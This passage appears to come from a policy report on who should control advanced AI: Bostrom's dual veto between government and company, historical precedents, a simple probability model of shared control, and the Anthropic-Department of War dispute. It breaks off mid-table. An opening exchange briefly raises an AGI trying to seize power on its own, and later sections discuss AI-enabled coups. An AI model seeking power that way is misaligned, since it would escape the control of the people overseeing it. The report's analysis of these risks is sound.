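Another critic thought the proposal amounted to letting companies do as they liked, and asked what would stop one of them from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answered that the host government could watch for this and intervene, and that people inside a government laboratory might attempt the same thing with nobody outside to stop them. The critic also asked about an AGI that tried to seize power on its own. Bostrom accepted that his model does not particularly address this, but said the other models share the problem. A researcher who works on plans to halt AI development objected that a halt before superintelligence would address it directly. Bostrom agreed that people who want to stop AGI altogether should look elsewhere.

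That exchange shows a limit of any dual veto, which allows either party to stop a dangerous project but doesn't require them to. If a company wants to win a race with its competitors and its government wants to win a race with China, both will consent to the project.

Ownership may make the company's consent even easier to obtain. An AI company's shareholders profit when it releases products, so the power to hold back a risky release would belong to people who lose money by using it. Bostrom's partial answer is that shareholders also have to live in the world the products change, that American law gives boards considerable freedom to consider things other than immediate profit, and that a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter includes a public purpose) has even more freedom. These allow restraint but do little to encourage it.

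Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, objected that the proposal was unfair. He argued that the founders and early investors of AGI companies have made catastrophe more likely, and that the proposal would reward them with a fortune and extra influence. Bostrom replied that societies do not normally confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules, and that moral praise and blame may be better tools. He added that higher taxes on extremely large gains would fit his model if they stayed well below 100 percent.

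When a participant worried that managers would enrich themselves at the public's expense, Bostrom replied that officials, university heads and charity executives misuse their positions too, so the critic would need a reason to think companies are worse. Someone suggested looking at measures of corruption, but he doubted that the academic literature would help much. The question might come down to how far one trusts the particular people likely to run the companies, compared with those likely to control a government project. Much of the case for two vetoes rests on this uncertainty. Someone who knew that one side was trustworthy would have little reason to involve the other, except as insurance against a change of leadership.

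*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* rates the concentration of power as "low" for a single company under open investment, "very low" for several, "medium" for the present arrangement and "high" for a Manhattan-style project. These ratings combine Bostrom's opinions with the summary writers' judgment and are not measurements. The table also lists company leaders alone as in control today, but the restriction on Fable 5 in June 2026 has since made that doubtful.

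### Contractors and the garrison state

The Cold War arrangement between the American security state and private companies offers some evidence, because the United States went through forty years of military rivalry without becoming a garrison state, one that taxes heavily, drafts its people, directs industry and suppresses dissent to build military strength. Aaron Friedberg (2000) set out to explain why in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*. The threat of war had pushed other states in that direction, since they needed tax collectors, bureaucracies and standing armies to survive. The United States had few nearby enemies and escaped this pressure for a century and a half, but it came under the same pressure after 1945.

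Friedberg examined how the government obtained five things between 1945 and about 1961: money, soldiers, weapons, military research and the industries that support defence. In each case, he found, the main alternative with serious backing at the time would have demanded more of society and needed a stronger and more intrusive central government. For weapons, the alternative was to make more of them in government arsenals and shipyards, but Washington relied on private contractors instead.

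He gives three reasons. The separation of powers obstructed anyone who wanted a more centralised system. Interest groups, inside and outside government, fought over each choice. And a widespread belief in limiting the state strengthened the groups that opposed expansion, because they could call their opponents "statist". Many people held this belief sincerely, and some of the most determined opponents of a larger state were its own highest officials. He thinks the more limited state that resulted helped the United States win, because it kept the economy inventive and the public willing to pay for a long contest, while the Soviet Union ran its economy from the centre.

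Friedberg admires the balance between supporters and opponents of big government, rather than the opponents themselves. Many southern Democrats who wanted a weak federal government were also racists, and he thinks that if the most committed opponents had won completely, the consequences for the United States and its allies might have been catastrophic. He did not think the balance held permanently. The Washington Examiner's *Fortress America* quotes his judgment that the constraints grew too weak in the 1960s, seriously damaging foreign policy, the economy and social cohesion.

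Historians disagree about whether the United States avoided becoming a garrison state. In a review, the political scientist Domin (2002) found Friedberg's book convincing, but the Claremont Review of Books contrasts it with the common academic view that the country did become one. Friedberg replies that the federal government was certainly larger in 1950 than in 1930, but much smaller than many influential people of the time thought it had to become. Comparing the government with the plans that failed is a reasonable test, though the result depends on how seriously one takes those plans.

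The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested that nuclear weapons explain the restraint, because they let a weak government have the world's most formidable armed force. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons were compatible with several strategies, including some that required a far stronger state, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and chose differently. Even if Krasner was wrong about the Cold War, his suggestion is worrying when applied to AI. A technology that produces great force with few people would reduce the state's need for taxpayers, soldiers and workers, and American society got its bargaining power largely from that need.

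The evidence that the country stayed free while using private contractors is stronger than the evidence that the contractors themselves restrained the state. In Friedberg's account, distrust of the state came first and was one reason the country relied on private firms. A country with the same firms but without that distrust might have turned out differently. Once private production exists, it does plausibly help to keep the state limited, because the government has fewer employees to command and the firms' owners can move their capital to civilian work. But those owners mostly wanted larger military budgets, and Eisenhower warned about the arms industry in 1961, just as the period that Friedberg admires was ending.

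The defence mergers of the 1990s, which the Pentagon subsidised, reduced even this benefit. One merger produced Lockheed Martin, which The American Prospect (2001) described as having $30 billion a year in business and more than 11 percent of the procurement budget. The magazine argued that such firms would make military spending politically harder to cut.

An arms maker also has no say over what happens to a weapon after delivery. Lockheed could not ground an air force that misused its aircraft. Cold War contractors may have limited how the state built up its power, but not how it used it. But an AI company that runs its model on its own computers, as OpenAI does for the Department of War, can see at least some of how the model is used and can cut off access.

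### Companies between the state and its targets

Technology companies that hold other people's data have been in a position to check the government for years. Alan Rozenshtein (2018), in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, uses that term for firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which dominate digital communications and data storage and whose cooperation the government needs in order to watch people. He argues that they have both financial and ideological reasons to resist. His main example is Apple's 2016 challenge to a court order to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that Rozenshtein was working at the Department of Justice when he released the article, so he was writing about companies that had opposed his own employer.

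In Rozenshtein's account, companies resist by refusing informal cooperation, handing over only what the law strictly requires, and going to court often. They design products that make surveillance harder, for example with encryption that they cannot undo themselves. They also campaign to persuade legislators and the public that the government is asking for too much.

Rozenshtein's more original argument is that this resistance strengthens the separation of powers over surveillance within the government. A police force or intelligence agency that gets data quietly from a willing company may never have to justify itself to anyone, but if the company refuses, the agency has to explain itself to a judge and perhaps to Congress. The dispute also draws in other parts of the executive, such as agencies concerned with exports or foreign relations, and officials within the surveillance agencies whose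 job is to limit surveillance. This improves on Bostrom's two-party picture in one respect, because a company too weak to defeat the government can bring in other parts of the government that are strong enough.

He thinks companies strengthen democratic control of surveillance when they rouse public opinion or bring courts and Congress into a decision, but weaken it when they redesign a product so that the government cannot carry out a search that a judge has lawfully approved, because engineers have then settled a question that belonged to voters. The Harvard Law Review's *Technology Developments in the Law* (2018), which discusses his article, stresses how much power this gives the firms. Law enforcement agencies had turned to technology companies for evidence in thousands of investigations within six months, and the companies could decide how easy or difficult it was to get.

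A company can also use its discretion to help the government. In June 2013 the press identified Google, Facebook and Microsoft as important sources of data for the NSA. Reason's *Just How Much Did Tech Companies Play Footsie With the NSA?* (2013) pointed out that firms wishing to resist had few options, because the demands were classified and a secret court heard any challenge. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received 1,856 surveillance requests in 2012. The government withdrew one, and the court refused none. This record suggests that litigation restrains the government less when outsiders cannot follow the case, though it does not prove that the judges were careless, since officials may have brought only requests they expected to win. Partnerships over military AI are likely to involve the same kind of secrecy.

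The incentives also differ. Apple sells phones to the public, and its customers can reward it for protecting them. In a classified contract, the customer is the government agency that the company would have to resist. An AI company may still want to refuse, to keep its other customers and its staff, but the commercial motive Rozenshtein describes is weaker there and may even encourage the company to comply.

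### When two controllers are safer than one

These arguments all depend on how often each side can stop the other. The model below uses simple arithmetic to make that dependence exact. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Consider one abuse, such as using an AI system to spy on political opponents. Suppose the state and the company each want it with chance *p*, and both want it at once with chance *s*. The chance that only the state wants it is then *p* − *s*, and the same is true for the company. If both want it, it happens. If only the state wants it, the company refuses, and the state gets its way anyway with chance *q*. If only the company wants it, the state objects, and the company gets its way anyway with chance *r*. In the report's terms, *q* measures compulsion and *r* measures capture.

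Adding up the three ways in which the abuse can happen gives

chance of abuse = *s* + (*p* − *s*)*q* + (*p* − *s*)*r* = *s* + (*p* − *s*)(*q* + *r*).

If either side had sole control, the chance would be *p*. Subtracting the chance under shared control from this gives (*p* − *s*)(1 − *q* − *r*). As long as the two sides do not always want the same things, sharing control therefore makes the abuse less likely exactly when *q* + *r* is less than 1.

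Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the two sides' wishes are independent, so *s* is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If each side can override the other one time in ten, *q* and *r* are both 0.1, and the chance of abuse is 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.072, a little over a third of the 0.2 under a single controller. If instead the state can override a refusing company eight times in ten and the company can override an objecting state three times in ten, the chance is 0.04 + 0.16 × 1.1 = 0.216, which is higher than under a single controller.

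Adding a second party can make things worse even if that party sometimes says no, because it may also want to commit abuses of its own. With *q* at 1 and *r* at 0, the state always wins, and the result is the same 0.2 as under state control. Any success the company has in getting its own abuses past the state adds to that figure. *q* + *r* exceeds 1 when the company gets its own abuses past an objecting state more often than it stops the state's abuses by refusing. In the second example, it gets its own abuses through three times in ten and stops the state's only twice in ten. That could easily happen if the two are strong on different subjects. A government might usually prevail on surveillance, for example, and a company on safety rules for its own products.

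The concern in the previous section was that the state and the company would come to want the same things, which here means that *s* rises towards *p*. The table holds *p* at 0.2 and changes only how often the two sides agree.

| Chance that both want the abuse (*s*) | One controller | Shared control, *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.1 | Shared control, *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
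| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

As the two sides' motives converge, the benefit of strong vetoes and the damage from weak ones both shrink to zero. The threshold between strong and weak does not move, because *s* cancels out of the comparison, so shared motives affect the size of the benefit or damage but not whether shared control helps. An observer who wants to know that should look at whether one side can override the other, for example whether an AI company can refuse the government and whether the government can control a contractor it relies on.

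The model leaves out several things, some of which favour the critics of partnership. It assumes that working together does not make either side more likely to want the abuse or more able to attempt it. But a government without advanced AI cannot misuse it, and the partnership may supply that AI. If *s* stays at a fifth of *p* and both overrides stay at 0.1, *p* would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.56 for the benefit to disappear. That is a large rise for a state that could have built the system alone, but perhaps not for a state that needed the partnership to get it.

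Pooled power may also make abuse more harmful. A company acting alone can spy on people, but a company and a government acting together can also arrest them. With a 0.072 chance of abuse rather than 0.2, shared control still has the lower expected harm unless the average abuse is about 2.8 times as harmful. The increase in harm is much larger than that in Forethought's coup scenarios, where a leader needs both a company's systems and an army that will deploy them.

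The two sides may also differ in how often they want the abuse, and then the simple threshold fails. Suppose the state wants it with chance 0.1, the company with chance 0.3 and both with chance 0.03, while *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5. The overrides add up to only 0.8, yet the chance of abuse is 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.186. That is lower than the 0.3 under the company alone but nearly twice the 0.1 under the state alone. Anyone who is confident that one side is much more trustworthy therefore has good reason to prefer that side in charge, so Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his doubts about whom to trust.

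Vetoes stop good decisions as well. Suppose each side has a 0.8 chance of favouring some beneficial step, such as giving hospitals early access to a model that finds weaknesses in their software, and there is a 0.64 chance that both favour it. If each side has a 0.1 chance of overriding the other's veto, the step goes ahead with chance 0.672, compared with 0.8 if one side decided alone. The loss is 12.8 percentage points, the same amount by which the vetoes reduced the chance of abuse in the first example. Whether that is a good trade depends on which mistakes are harder to undo. Delay is usually the safer mistake when the decision is whether to start a new training run. It is usually the more dangerous one when the decision is whether to withdraw a harmful system already in use, or to replace a temporary arrangement, such as open global investment, that has served its purpose, because a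 veto then keeps the system or arrangement in place.

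## Three other answers: closer union, full public ownership, and separation

Bostrom wants two vetoes because he doubts that anyone can know in advance which side will deserve trust. Other writers are more confident, and some of them trust elected officials to lead and think national strength requires the state and the AI industry to act as one. Others want the public to own the companies outright, because they expect any hybrid to leave private profit and influence inside the state. Libertarians and free-market conservatives mostly want the state to stay out, because they expect it to favour its friends and to interfere with what AI systems tell people.

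### Closer union

Cheng and Katzke disputed Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government-led project, and later writers on this subject argue mostly with him. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government might do this without literally nationalizing any company, by working with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture.

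Aschenbrenner called this a forecast, but he also argued for it. He thought private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models. He also thought companies racing each other could not slow down when safety required it, whereas a single project could give up part of its lead to solve a safety problem.

His best argument is that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon in the world, it belongs under the elected government's command, like other weapons. The US military could already seize power, he wrote, but old institutions prevent this, such as courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. Nobody proposes giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals as a further check. He added that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed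 Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

This is a serious challenge to the dual veto, but advanced AI would weaken one of the institutions on his list. Generals can refuse an illegal order because the ruler needs them to carry it out. Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' cooperation, since AI would do most of their work. The same would be true of a president whose armed forces ran on AI. Aschenbrenner does not apply the point to presidents, but Forethought's report on coups, published a year later, does.

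Aschenbrenner does suggest some restraints. Congress would fund the project and act as a check on it, and the Senate might confirm its key officials. Allied democracies would join, as Britain did under the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use nuclear weapons against a third party without the other's consent. A similar allied veto would limit what Washington could do. But Aschenbrenner concedes that hardly anyone has worked out the checks and balances. He also admits that his plan would privatize a weapon of mass destruction more than any before it, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

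In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions he examined were holding up, but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so the forecast could still come true. However, Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself, to bring the state in. After the milder break-ins of 2026, the president chose a voluntary accord rather than a takeover.

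The state may also have less reason to take over than he assumed. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that his conclusion follows if AGI is a single all-purpose oracle and army, but not if it is an input to thousands of products, each combining it with different tools. In that case a government can protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry. This objection is strong for most AI services but weaker for a model that can find weaknesses in any computer network, because a hospital defending its network and an attacker would use the same model.

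Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to defence and intelligence agencies, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska make a more moral case for union in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that engineers have a duty to help defend the country, because the protection of individual rights in the West made their industry possible. They point out that Silicon Valley began with military work, and that for a time after the Second World War its home county produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. In their view, the industry then wasted its talent on shopping, advertising and photo-sharing. Their central claim is that the West will need "the union of the state and the software industry" to remain dominant.

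Karp and Zamiska know that mixing business with national purpose makes many people uneasy, and reply that "purity comes at a cost". The restraint they offer is mostly shared belief. They want technology leaders to state and defend their beliefs publicly, within a common commitment to liberal values. This would have alarmed Mills, who thought a common outlook was what held the elite together. A reviewer for Econlib asked what role a partnership between engineers and political leaders would leave "for the rest of us".

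Robbins observes in *The Technological Republic (Review)* that the book builds towards the conclusion that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems. Karp's financial interest matters when he predicts what will happen to companies that disagree, though it does not make his argument false. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes his March 2026 warning that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and spurns the military will end up nationalized. If companies accept closer union with the government because they fear seizure, they will be poorly placed to restrain it afterwards.

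*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, by Benson Pham, a student, in the Hamiltonian Journal, sets out the most detailed safeguards. Pham proposes a "National AGI Consortium" with a federal charter, drawing on three precedents. The War Production Board, which directed American industry in the Second World War, put business executives in charge of mobilization. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has no laboratories of its own and hires programme managers for three to five years so that they do not become entrenched. In SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium founded in 1987, fourteen companies paid half of the $200 million annual budget and the Pentagon paid the rest.

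Pham's consortium would speed up permits and grid connections, give companies shared access to national laboratory computers, and pay for research that no single firm has enough reason to fund, such as ways to test models. It would not build AGI and could not develop AGI products of its own. Independent auditors would check its spending, the Defense Department would oversee it, and it would close unless Congress renewed it every five years. Pham considers capture the most serious objection to his plan and offers these rules as the answer. SEMATECH is a fair precedent for the plan, because its board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money after 1996.

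Two features of the plan work against these rules. Companies would hold a majority on the board, so the beneficiaries would decide how to use the public's money. Pham also wants the programme to last, so he assigns its work to match existing political interests. It would win support through energy projects for states that host data centres, procurement for districts that already depend on the Pentagon, and research grants for universities. He describes the five-year vote as a way to reaffirm this coalition. The vote is a weak threat because the programme exists partly to reward the legislators who will cast it. The result fits Gordon Adams's description of an iron triangle.

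The precedents are also less reassuring than Pham suggests. The War Production Board closed in 1945, but Mills's complaint was about the lasting influence of its executives. Pham accepts that no design removes the risk of capture and asks whether that risk is worse than inaction against China. That is a reasonable question, but anyone who assumes the alternative is always defeat can use it to excuse almost any weak safeguard.

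A lighter form of union could follow Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that funded and coordinated Covid-19 vaccines. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed this in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He relied on a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts, who doubted that the government could run a new Manhattan Project when the best researchers worked for a few private companies. Instead, the government would define the goal, set the tests, fund some ambitious research, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. The goal would be an AI system that does ten years' worth of AI research in one year. Laye is certain that a coordinated effort would build one within a year.

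Laye proposes hardly any restraint, and the government would also manage public disclosures. In Operation Warp Speed, his analogy, vaccine makers had to run large trials and convince the Food and Drug Administration, which already existed and could reject their vaccines. The officials running Laye's programme would set the tests and also want the companies to pass them. A version with an independent regulator would be much better, though it would probably take longer than a year.

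### Full public ownership

One way to keep private firms from having too much influence in a partnership is to exclude them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders base this conclusion on the history of AI companies. OpenAI's founders feared what Google and others would do with AI, and Anthropic's founders had similar fears, but both companies became large corporations that protect their investors. Schneier and Sanders infer that market pressure overrides good intentions, so a partnership with such a company would bring its incentives into government.

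In the essay on Schneier on Security, the takeover would follow a market failure and split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research half as a national laboratory, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity, with local or regional owners. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and executives and investors would get no golden parachute. The public bodies would try to make AI useful rather than to replace people with AGI, and they would train fewer competing models. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, which shows the idea is feasible on a small scale, though not at the frontier.

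National laboratories are an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to keep private influence out of the state, because contractors run most of them. Congress could own every AI model and still leave the daily decisions to a private operator. The essay calls for public operation as well as public ownership, presumably to avoid this, but it would need a different precedent.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes a closer precedent for public ownership. During the First World War the federal government began building a dam and explosives factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising a million jobs. Congress turned him down and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that generates and sells electricity. Advocates now want similar public control over computing, power and data.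 The comparison suits data centres better than research, because a dam is useful for decades, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months.

Supporters of public ownership also argue from fairness. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because the companies built it from humanity's collective work, and that any bailout should lead to nationalization. Senator Bernie Sanders used the same premise to propose that the government take half the shares of the largest companies, with votes and board seats. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) gives the libertarian reply that "influence does not create ownership", since every inventor uses earlier work. Neither argument settles who should have control. A tax could repay a debt to the public, and a government might need control over a dangerous technology even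 if it were owed nothing.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers the security state, bases his case for nationalization on the danger of fusing state and corporate power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. As an example of their influence, he cites a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting. He writes that it would let regulators block a model's release only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause a billion dollars of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But a company is still helping to write the rule that would decide when the government may block its models.

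Many readers thought he wanted a bailout. He replied on 2 November in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, unlike the owners of the French firms that the state bought at great expense in the 1980s. He sees who controls AI as a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take control.

That Act, as presidents have used it on AI companies so far, does not transfer ownership, and confiscation without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment. A larger problem is who would receive the technology. Ackerman is alarmed that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, yet nationalization would give the security state their models, staff and data centres and remove their ability to refuse. He answers that "the people must win", but his proposal depends on the people being able to control the agencies that would hold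 the technology. Schneier and Sanders face a milder form of this problem because they rely on Congress to supervise laboratories whose work the executive could classify.

### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill says about nationalization

A bill before the US Senate also mentions nationalization, but only as a possible option. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme's duties would include developing options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

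Under the clause, officials would prepare options, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry out most of them. The clause itself would not nationalize anything or authorize anyone to do so. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls it perhaps the most controversial clause in the bill, and reports that the sponsors regard planning for extreme cases as a strength. The bill was still a proposal when AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected its text in February 2026.

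The condition for this planning is looser than the word "superintelligence" implies. To qualify, a system must be able to work autonomously for long periods and "match or exceed" human performance in most domains, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. Matching people in most domains is close to the usual definition of AGI. The bill also does not define "seems likely", so in practice the Secretary of Energy would judge whether that condition is met.

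The testing rules would have more immediate effects. Anyone who develops a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part in the programme and hand over any code, training data or model weights the Secretary needed for it. A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that complied could still release a model that did badly in the tests, so the bill would not give the government a veto over dangerous models.

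It would, however, let the government obtain the weights, and the Department of Energy has some of the country's largest computers to run them on. The bill limits requests to what the programme needs, but contains no rule about what officials may do with the weights afterwards or who else in government may have them. For anyone worried about the state and the companies pooling their powers, this gap matters more than the reference to nationalization. The bill provides some outside scrutiny by requiring the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, and by ending the programme after seven years unless Congress renews it.

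### Separation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, responded in June 2026 to Sanders's plan and to reports that Trump officials were discussing shares in AI companies. He rejects both full nationalization and "soft" partnerships because they replace competition with political decisions. Once officials can help or harm particular firms, he argues, those firms will put their effort into pleasing officials. He would rely on broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

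His strongest evidence is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with that of the existing companies, because it relies on them to deliver the service. President Carter later brought him to the Board to work on the problem. Kahn, a lifelong Democrat, concluded that capture had gone so far that the only good remedy was to abolish the agency. The case counts directly against Pham's view that good design can control capture. It is less clear how much it applies to AI partnerships, most of which do not yet fix prices or decide who may enter the market.

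Thierer also worries about speech, which writers on the arms industry seldom had to consider. A government with a say over a chatbot might use it to change what citizens read, which it could not do with a fighter jet. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and expects officials to use similar powers over the output of AI models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has similarly warned of "corporate-government fusion".

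Another of his examples weakens the case for separation. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage. The government neither owned any part of those broadcasters nor partnered with them. Officials can pressure a company through licences, permits and export rules, and an AI company is subject to all of these even if it never signs a government contract. Separation would remove some of the means of pressure, and Thierer would remove others, but a company that has kept its distance may also have fewer allies in government when officials pressure it.

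Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, defends a narrower kind of independence in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, which he wrote during the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The Trump administration accepted both limits when it expanded the deal in July 2025 but later demanded their removal. Ball argues that private property includes the right to set the terms of a sale or to walk away from it. If the government punishes owners who decline to sell, they have no choice, even if it pays for what it takes. The same right is at issue in *Anthropic Officially Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated*, which describes the government's action as punishment for offering to sign some contracts and refusing others.

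Ball does not think Anthropic's terms were wise. He distinguishes a technical limit, such as a warranty that ends if a pilot flies a jet above a certain altitude, from a policy limit that forbids the pilot to fly there. The military routinely accepts technical limits. Anthropic's rule on weapons was partly a technical limit, because the company thought its models were too unreliable, but its rule on surveillance was mostly a policy limit. Ball thinks the military should probably not agree to policy limits. But he argues that the department could have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors to avoid such terms, without trying to ruin the company.

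Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, makes the best objection in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Voters did not choose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and cannot remove him, so it is hard to see why he should decide what the military may do. Thompson agrees with a version of this argument that he quotes from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, but his own argument is about power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson writes, no state will let a private company control it independently. He argues that the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader.

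This is a prediction about what states do, and it does not show that they are right to do it. It also depends on AI becoming more powerful, since Thompson accepts that current models do not rival the military. But if he is right, separation works only while AI is not very important. The same would be true of Bostrom's dual veto, which also needs a government that will tolerate a refusal it could override.

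Thompson and Ball agree more than their tone suggests. Both think Congress should set the limits on surveillance, but they disagree about who should limit it until Congress acts. Because Thompson wants Congress to decide, he would have companies defer to the elected government while they wait for new laws. Ball thinks Congress now passes so few laws that waiting means having no limits, and he warns that government control is not the same as democratic control.

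### Five positions and the facts they need

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much a company's property rights should count against military need. Others depend on facts, and one fact can affect several positions. If an AI company cannot refuse the government and survive, the dual veto and separation both lose their main protection. If the government cannot control a contractor it depends on, closer union gives companies more power than its supporters intend, and public ownership becomes more attractive. But public ownership works only to the extent that the public can see what the government is doing.

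| Position | Who should hold the veto | Danger it fears most | Factual claim it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership leads to fusion | Courts, legislators and protected civil servants outside the partnership | State and companies pool their powers and stop exposing each other | Money, careers and shared secrets wear away each side's willingness to object |
| Each side checks the other (dual veto) | Government and company, each able to stop the other | One person or body controls advanced AI alone | A company can refuse the government and survive |
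| Closer union | The elected government, with companies inside the project | A rival state gets there first, or a private executive commands a decisive weapon | The government can direct companies whose expertise it lacks |
| Full public ownership | The public, through Congress | Private profit and influence steer the state from inside | Legislators, courts and the press can see enough to hold a state AI body to account |
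| Separation | Each company over its own products, within laws that apply to everyone | Officials reward friends and control what AI systems tell people | Shareholdings, contracts and lobbying produce favouritism that better rules cannot prevent |

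## Can an AI company refuse the government?

The dual veto and separation both need an AI company that can refuse the government and survive. Anthropic tested this in 2026 by refusing to drop two limits on what the American military could do with its model, Claude. The company is still in business and has kept both limits. But the Department of War has shut it out, and two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether that was lawful.

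### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a looser usage policy than the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts.

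In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which meant the department could no longer accept Anthropic's restrictions without breaking its own rule.

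A military operation overseas made the dispute worse. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in the operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified it as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. In Lin's milder account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, there was no sign that anyone tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, still cited the comment as evidence of a "hostile posture".

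Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from federal systems on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

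On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker that sells to the military from using Claude to answer customer emails.

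Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Because the department had used two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to do the same in their case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes their reasoning, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Both courts later issued full rulings.

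| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
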